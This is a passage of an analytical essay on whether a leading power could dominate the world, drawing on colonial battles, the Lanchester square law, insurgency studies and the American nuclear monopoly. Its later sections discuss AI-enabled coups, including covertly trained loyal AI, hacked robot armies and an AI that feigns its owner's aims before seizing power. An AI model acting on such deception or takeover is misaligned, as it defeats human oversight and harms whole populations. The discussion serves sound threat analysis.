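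If this is right, Europe's lead came from rivalry between evenly matched states. Each could copy its neighbours' improvements, so Europeans as a group outpaced the rest of the world without any one state getting far ahead of the others.

### Steamships, quinine and rapid-fire guns

European control outside Europe nearly tripled between 1800 and 1914. The historian Daniel Headrick explained this in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) by showing how nineteenth-century industry and medicine helped Europeans get inland, survive there, defeat larger armies and hold what they had taken.

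Sailing warships could dominate a coast, but armed steamers could also go up rivers against the wind and current, which sailing ships could not easily do. In tropical Africa, however, malaria killed most Europeans who went far inland. Of the 48 Europeans who joined Macgregor Laird's steamer expedition up the Niger in 1832, only nine survived. William Baikie took another steamer up the river in 1854, gave his crew regular doses of quinine to prevent malaria and brought everyone back alive.

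Guns improved most after the middle of the nineteenth century. A soldier with a muzzle-loading musket could fire two or three shots a minute and usually had to stand up to reload. By the 1870s, a breech-loading rifle let him fire about ten while lying down. The Maxim gun, a machine gun developed in 1884, fired up to 600 a minute. Telegraph cables and railways helped small European garrisons call for reinforcements and get them quickly.

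Britain fought the First Opium War with China (1839–1842) before most of these guns existed, but the war showed how useful steamers could be. Britain attacked after Chinese officials destroyed opium belonging to British merchants. It eventually sent about 19,000 soldiers, many of them Indian, against an empire with hundreds of thousands of troops and some 400 million people. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer that needed less than two metres of water, could attack forts and war junks in channels too shallow for large warships. In January 1841, the British killed more than 200 defenders at Chuenpi, near Canton, and none of their own men died.

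In 1842 steamers towed the British sailing fleet up the Yangtze to where the Grand Canal crosses it. The canal carried grain to Beijing, so the fleet could cut off part of the capital's food supply. The Chinese government made peace within weeks. Over the whole war the British lost about 70 men in battle and many more to disease. Chinese losses are uncertain, but some estimates of the killed and wounded are as high as 20,000.

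China handed over Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars. Britain had forced these terms on the Chinese government, but they covered only a limited range of subjects. The emperor continued to tax and govern the country, and Britain had no means of replacing him.

### What happened at Omdurman

The most lopsided battle of the period was fought at Omdurman in Sudan on 2 September 1898. Herbert Kitchener commanded 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers. He had 44 field guns and 20 Maxim guns on land, and gunboats on the Nile carried more of both. About 52,000 followers of the Khalifa, who ruled the Islamic state founded by the Mahdi, attacked him in daylight across open ground. About 11,000 of them died and perhaps 13,000 more were wounded. Kitchener's army had 48 men killed and nearly 400 wounded.

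Modern weapons had failed against the same enemy in 1883, when the Mahdi's followers destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 under a British officer, William Hicks. The army had modern rifles and artillery, but Hicks had marched it into dry country, where it ran short of water. Kitchener spent more than two years on his advance and built a railway across the desert to supply it. At Omdurman he waited with his back to the river and let the Khalifa's army come to him.

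Kitchener's army lost many more men when it gave up its advantage. A British cavalry regiment of fewer than 400 men charged with lances and swords into a hidden body of the Khalifa's infantry. The regiment suffered about 70 casualties in a few minutes, including 21 of the army's 48 dead.

### How much quality makes up for numbers

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a formula for weighing better weapons against larger numbers. Suppose A and B are the numbers of fighters on the two sides. Each fighter on side A puts enemies out of action at a rate a, and each fighter on side B does so at a rate b. The two sides then shrink as follows:

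dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If both sides fight to the end, the side that starts with the larger of aA² and bB² wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The square appears because a larger force does more damage and also loses a smaller share of its strength with each casualty.

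If 100 fighters face 1,000, the smaller side needs 100 times the quality per fighter to match the larger side, since 100 × 100² and 1 × 1,000² both equal a million. If it can fight the 1,000 as ten separate groups of 100, one after another, each group has a strength of 10,000, for a total of 100,000, and the smaller side needs only ten times the quality. This supports Kokotajlo's point about defeating rivals one at a time.

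The square law assumes that everyone on both sides can hit any enemy, that survivors always find new targets, and that no one runs away, takes cover or receives help. It fits rifle fire across open ground better than other kinds of fighting. When people fight hand to hand in a narrow place, most of the larger army has to wait to fight. For such cases, Lanchester proposed a linear law, under which a side outnumbered ten to one needs only ten times the quality.

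The Khalifa's army at Omdurman was twice the size of Kitchener's, so under the square law each of Kitchener's soldiers had to be about four times as effective as each of the Khalifa's to match it. The losses imply that each was about 400 times as effective if only deaths count, or about 90 times if the wounded count too. At 90 times, Kitchener could in theory have matched an army more than nine times the size of his own.

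The figure reflects how the battle was fought as well as his weapons. Shells and bullets hit most of the attackers before they could do any harm, so the battle did not meet the assumption that both sides can always reach each other. Some of the Khalifa's commanders had wanted to attack at night. That, or a fight in the streets of Omdurman, would have let more of their men get close, and the figure would have been much lower with the same weapons.

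### When the better-armed side lost

British troops with breech-loading rifles lost badly to the Zulu kingdom at Isandlwana in southern Africa on 22 January 1879. Their commander, Lord Chelmsford, had taken about half his force to look for the enemy, leaving some 1,800 men in a camp without trenches or a ring of wagons. About 20,000 Zulus, mostly armed with spears and shields, attacked the camp's thin firing line and went around its ends. They killed about 1,300 of the defenders and probably lost at least 1,000 men.

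Later that day, 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus attacked a mission station at Rorke's Drift, a few miles away. About 150 men defended it from behind walls of grain bags and biscuit boxes, and 17 of them died. They had the same rifles as the men at Isandlwana and were even more heavily outnumbered. But the walls were short enough for 150 men to defend and kept most of the Zulus out of reach, so the Zulus gained less from their greater numbers.

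Britain could also recover from losing a battle, which the Zulu kingdom could not. It sent reinforcements, and in July Chelmsford advanced on the royal capital, Ulundi, with more than 5,000 men in a hollow square protected by artillery and Gatling guns. Fewer than 20 of his men and more than 1,000 Zulus were killed, and the kingdom lost its independence soon afterwards.

Ethiopia did better because its army also had modern weapons. Italy claimed a protectorate over the country, and in 1896 it sent about 17,000 men against Emperor Menelik II near Adwa. Menelik had spent years buying rifles and artillery from France, Russia and Italy itself. He brought about 100,000 men, most of them with firearms. The Italian columns lost touch with one another in the mountains the night before the battle, partly because their maps were poor, and the Ethiopians defeated them one at a time. Italy lost about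 6,000 men killed and several thousand captured. The Ethiopians also lost thousands, but Italy recognised their independence that October.

For each of the four battles, the table gives the quality per fighter that the better-armed side would have needed under the square law to offset its smaller numbers.

| Battle | Better-armed side | Opponents | Quality needed | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isandlwana, 1879 | 1,800 | 20,000 | about 120 times | Zulus |
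| Rorke's Drift, 1879 | 150 | at least 3,000 | at least 400 times | British |
| Adwa, 1896 | 17,000 | 100,000 | about 35 times | Ethiopians |
| Omdurman, 1898 | 25,800 | 52,000 | about 4 times | British and Egyptians |

The square law predicts the results at Adwa and Omdurman reasonably well. At Adwa, it implies that Italian rifles had to be about 35 times as effective as Ethiopian ones to make up for the difference in numbers, and they were nowhere near that. The law does not explain why the British lost at Isandlwana and won at Rorke's Drift. Their technology let them defeat much larger forces, but only if they chose good positions and kept the enemy from getting behind them.

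Ethiopia had caught up in rifles but had not built the industry to make them. When Italy invaded again in 1935, it used aircraft and poison gas, which Menelik's successors could neither match nor buy in time, and it took Addis Ababa in seven months.

### How Japan caught up

Japan started further behind than Ethiopia in some ways, but it later made its own modern weapons. In 1853 four American warships, two of them steamers, arrived near the capital, Edo, to demand that Japan open its ports. Japanese officials knew that China had lost the Opium War, and they signed a treaty the next year. Later treaties limited Japan's control over its own tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. The British navy bombarded the city of Kagoshima in 1863, and ships from four Western countries destroyed the coastal batteries at Shimonoseki in 1864. Leaders from the two domains that had been attacked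 then bought Western arms and helped overthrow the government in 1868.

The new government, named after the emperor Meiji, abolished the feudal domains, introduced a national land tax and began to conscript soldiers. It hired British naval instructors and French and German army officers, sent students abroad to learn engineering, and built dockyards and arsenals whose output could eventually replace imported ships and guns. In 1905, 52 years after giving in to four foreign ships, Japan defeated Russia, a European great power. At Tsushima that year, the Japanese navy destroyed most of a Russian fleet, killing more than 4,000 men and losing 117.

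Access to weapons was not enough. China also set up arsenals and bought German battleships, but lost a war to Japan in 1894–95. China's government was slower than Japan's to reform its finances, and it left much of its army and navy under regional officials, some of whom kept their forces out of the war. Japan also had more time than the Māori tribes that Hongi attacked in the early 1820s, because no Western power tried to conquer it while it was weak.

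Rivalry between the leading countries also helped Japan catch up. By 1914, Hoffman writes, Japan was the only non-European power apart from the United States that would dare stand up to European forces, and it was still borrowing their technology. Europeans had been willing to sell it. Britain wanted a counterweight to Russia in East Asia, so it let its shipyards supply the Japanese navy and made Japan its ally in 1902. If one state had controlled all the advanced shipyards, it would have had much less reason to help Japan.

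## Why the stronger side can win battles and fail to rule

The four American warships that reached Edo in 1853 got Japan to open its ports, but their crews could not have governed the country. A state with better weapons may be able to destroy an enemy's army, force its government to make a concession, hold its territory or govern its people, and each of these tends to be harder than the last. Bombs and shells can destroy an army from a distance. A concession requires an enemy government that can carry it out, and it may last only as long as that government fears another attack. Holding territory requires garrisons. Governing also requires collecting taxes, settling disputes and finding out who is resisting, and conquerors have nearly always needed help from the conquered to do this.

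The leading civilisation could avoid this work by giving orders to existing governments. But it would then depend on them to rule, and people can overthrow a government that takes orders from a foreign power.

### Kuwait, Vietnam and Afghanistan

In early 1991 an American-led coalition of nearly 800,000 troops drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. After more than five weeks of bombing, the ground war took only 100 hours. About 240 coalition soldiers died in action, fewer than one in 3,000. Iraq gave up Kuwait and accepted weapons inspectors. But the coalition had not tried to replace Saddam Hussein, who crushed revolts in most of Iraq's provinces that March and ruled for another 12 years. When the United States set out to replace him in 2003, it took Baghdad in three weeks and had lost about 140 soldiers by May, but almost 4,500 Americans had died by the time its troops left in 2011.

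The political scientist Stephen Biddle doubted that technology alone could explain even the 1991 victory over Iraq. In *Military Power* (2004), he argued that the way an army uses its forces matters more than how many it has or how advanced they are. Since 1918, armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups while others fire, and keeping reserves well behind the front. Biddle thought that better weapons give a large advantage only against an army that fails to do this well. The Iraqis prepared their positions badly and posted too few lookouts. In his computer simulation of one of the war's tank battles, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis avoided such mistakes, even though the Americans had the same equipment. However, his cases involve armies whose weapons were at most a generation or so apart, and cover would not protect soldiers from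 a weapon that could locate them behind it.

The United States won most of the battles in Vietnam but lost the war. In 1965 it had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, compared with North Vietnam's 19 million people and 256,000 troops (Arreguín-Toft, *How the Weak Win Wars*, 2001). The North's leaders studied their early defeats and concluded that American firepower would destroy their regular units in almost any open battle. They moved more of their resources into guerrilla war and taught their regular troops to get so close that the Americans could not call in artillery without hitting their own men. American bombing of the North from 1965 to 1968 did not persuade it to stop supporting the guerrillas. About 58,000 Americans died in the war, and Vietnam later estimated that 1.1 million fighters had died on its own side. The United States withdrew its troops in 1973, and the North conquered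 South Vietnam two years later.

The war in Afghanistan began much better for the Americans. In late 2001 a few hundred special forces soldiers and intelligence officers, helped by air strikes and Afghan allies, brought down the Taliban government in about two months. The Belfer Center's *How the Weak Win Wars*, a summary of Arreguín-Toft's later work, still says the United States won the war "in a few months", whereas the Soviet Union had lost after a decade. But the Taliban regrouped and fought on as guerrillas. At its peak the American-led force had more than 130,000 troops. The United States lost more than 2,400 service members and spent roughly $2 trillion, and in August 2021 the Taliban took back Kabul.

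### Unequal stakes

France had ruled Indochina, which included Vietnam, for more than 60 years with a locally based army of only 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 men there and was losing. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, explained such defeats by what each side had at stake. The Vietnamese could not invade France or the United States, so the war never threatened the survival of either. For the Vietnamese, who faced occupation, the war was total. The stronger side could therefore use only a small part of its strength before its citizens began to ask why they were making sacrifices for the war. Even at their peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam were only about a quarter of 1 percent of the American population.

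Under these conditions, the guerrillas need only survive until the stronger side gives up. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger as saying in 1969 that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose." France lost only 3 percent of its forces in Indochina when the Vietnamese captured its base at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but the French government lost the will to continue. In Algeria, the French army destroyed the rebels' network in the capital in 1957, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. But the army's use of torture increased opposition in France to the war, and France gave up Algeria in 1962 even though it had sent 400,000 troops there.

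Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often convince themselves a small war is vital. Britain fought the Boers in South Africa partly because it believed its empire depended on the sea route to India. He adds that Mack cannot explain why some of these wars end quickly, or why weak states have won more often over time even when the gap in power was similar.

A state trying to secure permanent control of the world would have more at stake than the United States had in Vietnam. It might fear that any rival it left alone would later try to dominate it, and its citizens might accept much heavier losses. But it would also have to keep many countries subdued at once.

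### How often the stronger side wins

Vietnam and Afghanistan are famous partly because the stronger side lost, so they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Arreguín-Toft examined the wars since 1800 that killed an average of at least 1,000 people a year in battle. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, since it usually had commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the result was still at least five times the weaker side's. The table combines the victories listed in his book *How the Weak Win Wars* with strategy figures from his earlier 2001 article, which covers slightly fewer wars.

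| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side | Wars in which the sides used opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

In the article, he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, which makes that side's record look somewhat worse. The record also depends on when the wars were counted. In the book, the stronger side won 143 of 200 wars, or 71.5 percent. The table accounts for 141 of these victories. The other two must be Afghanistan and Iraq, the only wars he left out of the table for being too recent, so he evidently counted both as American victories.

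Arreguín-Toft explains the results by strategy. He calls a strategy direct if it aims to destroy the enemy's forces and indirect if it aims to break the enemy's will. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla war, and the stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly through attacks on civilians. The stronger side won 76 percent of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy. When they used opposite kinds, the weaker side won 63 percent of the time, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7. He thinks the weak have done better since 1945 because many insurgents copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla methods while the major armies prepared for tank battles.

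By his own figures, this accounts for only a small part of the change. If the weaker side had always won 63 percent of the wars with opposite strategies and 24 percent of the others, its share of all victories would have risen from 26 percent in the first period to 33 percent in the last. It actually rose from 12 to 51 percent.

The wars in which both sides used indirect strategies pose the biggest problem for the fourth premise, because they suggest that a sufficiently ruthless army can defeat guerrillas. Russia overcame the Murids of the Caucasus in 1859 after cutting down most of the forests that sheltered them. Britain defeated the Boers in 1902 after putting their families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. Arreguín-Toft warns that such methods can provoke opposition at home and intervention from abroad. A leading civilisation that ignored its own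 public and had no serious rivals would have less to fear from either.

### Machines and insurgents

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, studied only guerrilla wars, using 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. Each had at least 1,000 battle deaths and at least 100 casualties on each side. They counted a win for the government or occupier only if it destroyed the insurgents' organisation or ended the war without making political concessions. Great powers won 81 percent of these wars before the First World War and 40 percent afterwards. Other states won 80 percent before it and 33 percent afterwards.

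Lyall and Wilson attribute much of the decline to machines. Before the First World War, armies took most of their food and fodder from the people around them, often by force. In the process, soldiers learned who was feuding with whom and who might inform. A modern army brings its own fuel and spare parts and travels in vehicles, so its soldiers meet fewer local people and find it harder to tell insurgents from everyone else. If they punish the wrong people, they create more insurgents.

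To test this, Lyall and Wilson divided armies since 1918 into four groups by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle. The least mechanised had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle and the most mechanised had between 11 and 108. Moving from the least to the most mechanised group lowered the expected chance of victory by 50 percent (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 89 percent). For wars since 1945, the estimate was 61 percent (interval 3 to 116 percent). A probability cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so the results support the direction of the effect much better than its size. They also found that a state's overall economic and military power improved its chances before 1918 but had no clear effect afterwards.

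Later work has questioned how the mechanism operates. In *Rage and the Machines*, Mehrl (2023) found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed from 1989 to 2016, although we would expect armies that cannot tell insurgents from civilians to kill more civilians. This does not refute Lyall and Wilson, since the extra fighting power of mechanised forces might offset their lack of information. Van Wie and Jacob Walden studied American and British units in Iraq, and Van Wie concludes that an army's equipment should always be considered together with how the army uses it, which is close to Biddle's view of conventional battles.

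### What these wars cannot show

None of these studies includes a gap as large as the one in Drexler's argument. Because Arreguín-Toft multiplies population by troops, a country with just over three times as many of each counts as ten times as powerful. By this measure, the United States' advantage over North Vietnam was about 53 to 1 after the halving, but only about tenfold in people and tenfold in troops. His measure also leaves out technology. We cannot use these wars to predict what would happen if one side's weapons or research were a thousand times better.

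The samples also leave out countries that gave in with little fighting. Denmark surrendered to Germany within hours in April 1940, and too few people died for the invasion to count as a war of its own. The weaker states in these studies mostly thought they had some chance of holding out, so the figures probably understate what a very strong state can achieve by threats.

The studies are more useful as evidence about why strong states lose. The losing states lacked either the will to keep fighting or the information to find their enemies, and more firepower did not provide either. For the fourth premise to hold, future technology would have to provide both.

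### Ruling without soldiers and officials

Drexler expected machines to infiltrate and govern a territory as well as conquer it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) develops this idea in more detail for AI, although it is mainly about how a small group could seize power in its own country. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers who are willing to shoot, officials who carry out orders and workers who turn up. Some of these people will refuse to do something they think is wrong or expect to fail, which has limited what rulers can do.

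AI systems that surpassed the best human experts and could control capable robots would remove this dependence. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of such a system, each thinking about as fast as a person. The range is wide because estimates of the human brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. The copies would not need sleep, so each could work almost five times as many hours a year as an American worker.

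A would-be ruler would also need these systems to be loyal. A president might openly insist that military robots obey him, perhaps during a crisis when there was little time for debate. The head of an AI company might secretly train its systems to serve him and have them build the same loyalty into every later generation, including the ones the army bought. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan a coup or hack into the army's existing robots.

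The plotters might not need to control the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 soldiers carried out a coup in Dahomey in 1967 and ten did so in Ghana in 1981. These groups succeeded because nobody stopped them. In Gabon, another of their examples, about 150 soldiers overthrew the president in 1964, but French troops put him back in office within two days.

The new ruler could use AI to watch the population and replace anyone who went on strike. He could eventually replace his own supporters too. If the coup took place in the country that led in AI, Davidson and his co-authors think he might go on to control the rest of the world.

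Someone who seizes power at home takes over a working police force, tax system and set of courts, but a foreign conqueror may find that the officials have fled and the records are gone. Still, automation would address several reasons occupiers have lost. If robots did the fighting, few of the occupier's people would die, so its public would have less reason to demand withdrawal. The mechanised armies that Lyall and Wilson studied knew too little about the people around them, but AI systems could do much of the work of informants by speaking every local language and monitoring millions of phones and cameras at once.

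A ruler whose machines produced everything he wanted would also need less from the people he ruled. Most conquerors wanted labour or taxes, which meant leaving people alive and free enough to work. This ruler could settle for preventing armed resistance, since strikes would not hurt him. He would have less reason to treat the population well, or even to let it survive.

### What could go wrong with automated rule

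Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that their argument requires AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote. It also requires a great many robots. They cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual treats 20 troops or police for every 1,000 inhabitants as a common minimum. If a robot working around the clock replaced each of them, a country of 40 million people would need 800,000 robots. Running them would cost about $126 billion a year at $18 an hour, somewhat more than the United States spent each year at the height of the Afghan war, and about $7 billion at $1 an hour.

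Garrisoning the whole world would take about 160 million robots. At $18 an hour each, they would cost $25 trillion a year, most of the annual output of the United States. At $1 an hour, they would cost $1.4 trillion. These figures leave out the robots that resistance fighters would destroy, but a tireless machine might do the work of several soldiers. Cheap robots would make the cost manageable, but the leader would still have to build them. If it started with a million and doubled the number every year, it would take more than seven years to reach 160 million, and the rest of the world could use that time to catch up.

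Opponents could also sabotage a robot army by jamming its signals, cutting its power supply or attacking the factories that made its spare parts. Davidson and his co-authors worry that someone could take over much of an automated army by hacking it, because a few AI systems might have designed most of its equipment and left the same flaws in all of it. That danger would remain after the new ruler took charge. Human soldiers can mutiny too, but they rarely all change sides at once.

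The machines might also be unreliable. Davidson and his co-authors expect AI systems to be easier to fool than people, because they often know less about their situation. They were writing about leaders who trick military systems into supporting a coup, but insurgents could also feed false information to an occupier's systems. More seriously, a system might only pretend to share its owner's aims and later seize power. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a coup would make this easier, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. Such a takeover could ruin the ruler's plans, but everyone else would then be ruled by the machines.

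Defenders would probably have some of the same tools. To prevent coups, Davidson and his co-authors recommend giving several independent institutions access to the most capable AI and buying military systems from more than one supplier. Other countries would have their own models, and people resisting an occupation could keep copies of open-weight ones. They could make the occupation expensive without matching the occupier's capabilities. In Ukraine, drones that cost a few hundred dollars have destroyed tanks worth millions. An occupier might confiscate computers and control the electricity supply, but that would be hard across a whole country without a large garrison already there.

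Resistance fighters would have a much better chance if another state could supply them. Lyall and Wilson estimate that substantial outside support for insurgents lowers the expected chance of defeating them by 87 percent. A leading civilisation that conquered one country at a time would face this problem until very late, because every undefeated government would have a reason to help the resistance in the conquered countries. If it could defeat all of them at once, no other state would be left to send help.

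## Why the American nuclear monopoly did not bring world rule

For just over four years, only the United States could make atomic bombs. It tested the first in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union, its only serious rival, did not test one until 29 August 1949. American leaders expected their monopoly to end, and some prominent people urged them to use it before it did. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or threaten war to stop it from building a bomb. The fifth premise requires a leader that is willing to use its lead, so it matters whether the United States chose not to dominate the world or was never strong enough to do so.

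### How strong the monopoly was

Very few Americans knew how many bombs their country had. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control. He asked whether the country had five, 50 or 500 bombs, and complained that only a small circle of officials could answer.

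The government published the stockpile totals decades later. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives lower numbers than Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of historical statistics. The two sets of figures may be from different times of year, since the historian David Rosenberg dates the lower figures for 1946 to 1948 to July.

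| Year | Weapons, Department of Energy | Total yield, megatons | Weapons, Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

Even these figures overstate what the United States could have used at short notice. In the spring of 1947 it probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. Each bomb weighed about 4.5 tonnes, and 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Through 1948 the air force had only about 30 B-29 bombers that could carry them, all based in New Mexico. The B-29 could not fly from the United States to Moscow and back, so an attack would have depended on bases abroad. In January 1949 the new head of Strategic Air Command, Curtis LeMay, ordered his crews to make a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and none of them completed the mission as planned.

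A war plan of December 1948 called for 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The following May, a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. Even assuming that the bombers would get through, the committee did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing into western Europe and the Middle East. The Soviet Union had won its war with Germany despite losing about 27 million people, ten times the committee's estimate.

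Western intelligence estimated that the Soviet army had 175 divisions. Later research suggests that only about a third were at full strength. Soviet forces had shrunk from more than 11 million people in 1945 to fewer than 3 million. But American forces had shrunk too, from 12 million to about 1.5 million, and American planners expected to lose much of western Europe at the start of a war.

A reader of Grace's online guide to Bostrom suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and making more bombs while its enemy was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The second reader seems right, because the United States had only two bombs in 1945 and nine the next year. The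 first reader's plan was more plausible by 1949, though the Harmon committee still doubted that bombing would be enough.

### Proposals to use the monopoly

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to put nuclear technology under international control. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect all countries for violations. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and did not want to lose its own veto in an organisation where the United States and its friends had most of the votes. A United Nations commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the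 plan never took effect.

If the plan had worked, the authority would have been something like a limited singleton, created by consent. But the Soviet Union could refuse the plan without penalty and continue its own bomb project.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had gone to prison in 1918 for his pacifist writing. But according to The Spectator (1996), he proposed in 1946 to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs while it had none, and to use them if it tried to impose communism on the West by force. He also wanted the West to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic energy. *Europe's Fate in New War*, a newspaper report of a lecture he gave in Amsterdam in October 1947, says he expected that if war came after the Soviet Union had bombs, Soviet troops would occupy the western part of the Continent and American troops would occupy Britain. Each side would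 then bomb the territory the other occupied.

Scholars still argue about whether this was a call for preventive war, a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, says it was not, because Russell proposed a conditional threat that was supposed to prevent war. Perkins also thinks Russell believed his policy would not require war. But a serious threat of this kind leads to war if the other side refuses. In a BBC interview in 1959, Russell said he had favoured preventive war and did not repent of it. He had hoped the Soviet Union would give way, but he accepted that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. Blitz considers some of Russell's later accounts of his position mistaken.

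Others were blunter. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the atomic bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann also favoured attacking early. In 1950, a year after the Soviet test, the air force suspended the commandant of the Air War College after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

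### Why the United States held back

The political scientist George Quester treated American restraint as a puzzle in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), because a government that expected to face Soviet bombs one day had an obvious reason to prevent it. A shortage of bombs explains this restraint well in 1946 but poorly in the early 1950s. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, lists 369 American warheads and five Soviet ones in 1950, and 1,436 and 120 in 1953. The United States still had about twelve times as many in 1953, and Soviet bombers could hardly reach American cities and return. It still did not attack, but the risks had also grown, because the Soviet Union could by then bomb America's allies in Europe.

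American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1948 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union might have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. It repeated these dates on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. Paper filters on weather aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion, but according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe the monopoly was over without more evidence. A government that expected to keep its monopoly until 1953 had little reason to hurry. But this cannot be the whole explanation either, because officials reconsidered preventive war in 1950, when they knew about the Soviet bomb, and rejected it again.

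Moral and political objections could explain American restraint in both periods. In 1948 President Truman told his advisers that the atomic bomb killed women, children and unarmed people and was not an ordinary military weapon. Voters and soldiers were also tired of war. In January 1946, thousands of American soldiers in Manila, Paris and Frankfurt demonstrated to be sent home. The United States would also have had to decide what to do with the Soviet Union after bombing it, and lacked the troops and public support to occupy the largest country in the world.

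Until about 1948, the United States probably could not have used its monopoly to take control of the world. After that it came closer to having the means, but its leaders were unwilling to try.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that the United States might have been able to create a singleton in two ways. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened or attacked any country that started a nuclear programme, or used the bomb as a bargaining chip to obtain a strong world authority. He thought human organisations might pass up such an opportunity because they dislike risk, settle for less than total power, misjudge their own strength or cannot agree among themselves. He expected these reasons to matter less to a superintelligence.

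One of Grace's readers illustrated the point about risk with a gamble that offered a 50 percent chance of world hegemony and a 50 percent chance of destruction. The United States would probably have declined it. Suppose an AI valued hegemony at 100, its present position at 10 and destruction at zero. The gamble would be worth 50 on average, so an AI that cared only about the average would accept. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have found this much harder.

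The history supports Bostrom's claim that leaders can decline to use an advantage, but it is only one case. Truman governed a democracy that had just finished a world war. With the same monopoly, Stalin might have acted differently, and so might a later American president who feared that a rival was about to gain permanent control.

### Whether nuclear threats can force concessions

A leader might prefer threatening to fighting, since a threat that works avoids the losses of a war. In a study of 210 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear states got what they demanded 20 percent of the time and other states 32 percent of the time. They argue in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that using them over anything less than survival would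 do a state enormous political damage. Targets therefore tend to doubt nuclear threats meant to force concessions, but find a threat to retaliate for destroyed cities much easier to believe.

These success rates do not prove that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. A nuclear power may get its way on easy matters without threatening anyone, and make open threats over harder ones. Most of the threats were also made when more than one country had the bomb.

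The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from cutting the land routes to the western parts of Berlin in June 1948. Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union kept up the blockade for almost a year and gave up only after American and British aircraft had shown that they could supply the city. It did not shoot the aircraft down, perhaps partly because it feared atomic war.

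### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power today

The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to answer an American attack until 1949, whereas a country that lags in technology today might have hundreds. Gubrud thought nanotechnology might eventually defeat such an arsenal, and recent writers have asked whether AI could. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about the question for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, explained in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An attacker could try to remove that capability by destroying the weapons before launch, cutting the links between leaders and their forces, or shooting down the missiles that survived.

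Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels further, but modern submarines are so quiet that two of them sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for surface wakes. The defender could jam the sensors or play recorded submarine noises from decoys. Winter-Levy says that from the 1960s to the 1980s the United States was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters, but was never good enough to be sure of destroying them all.

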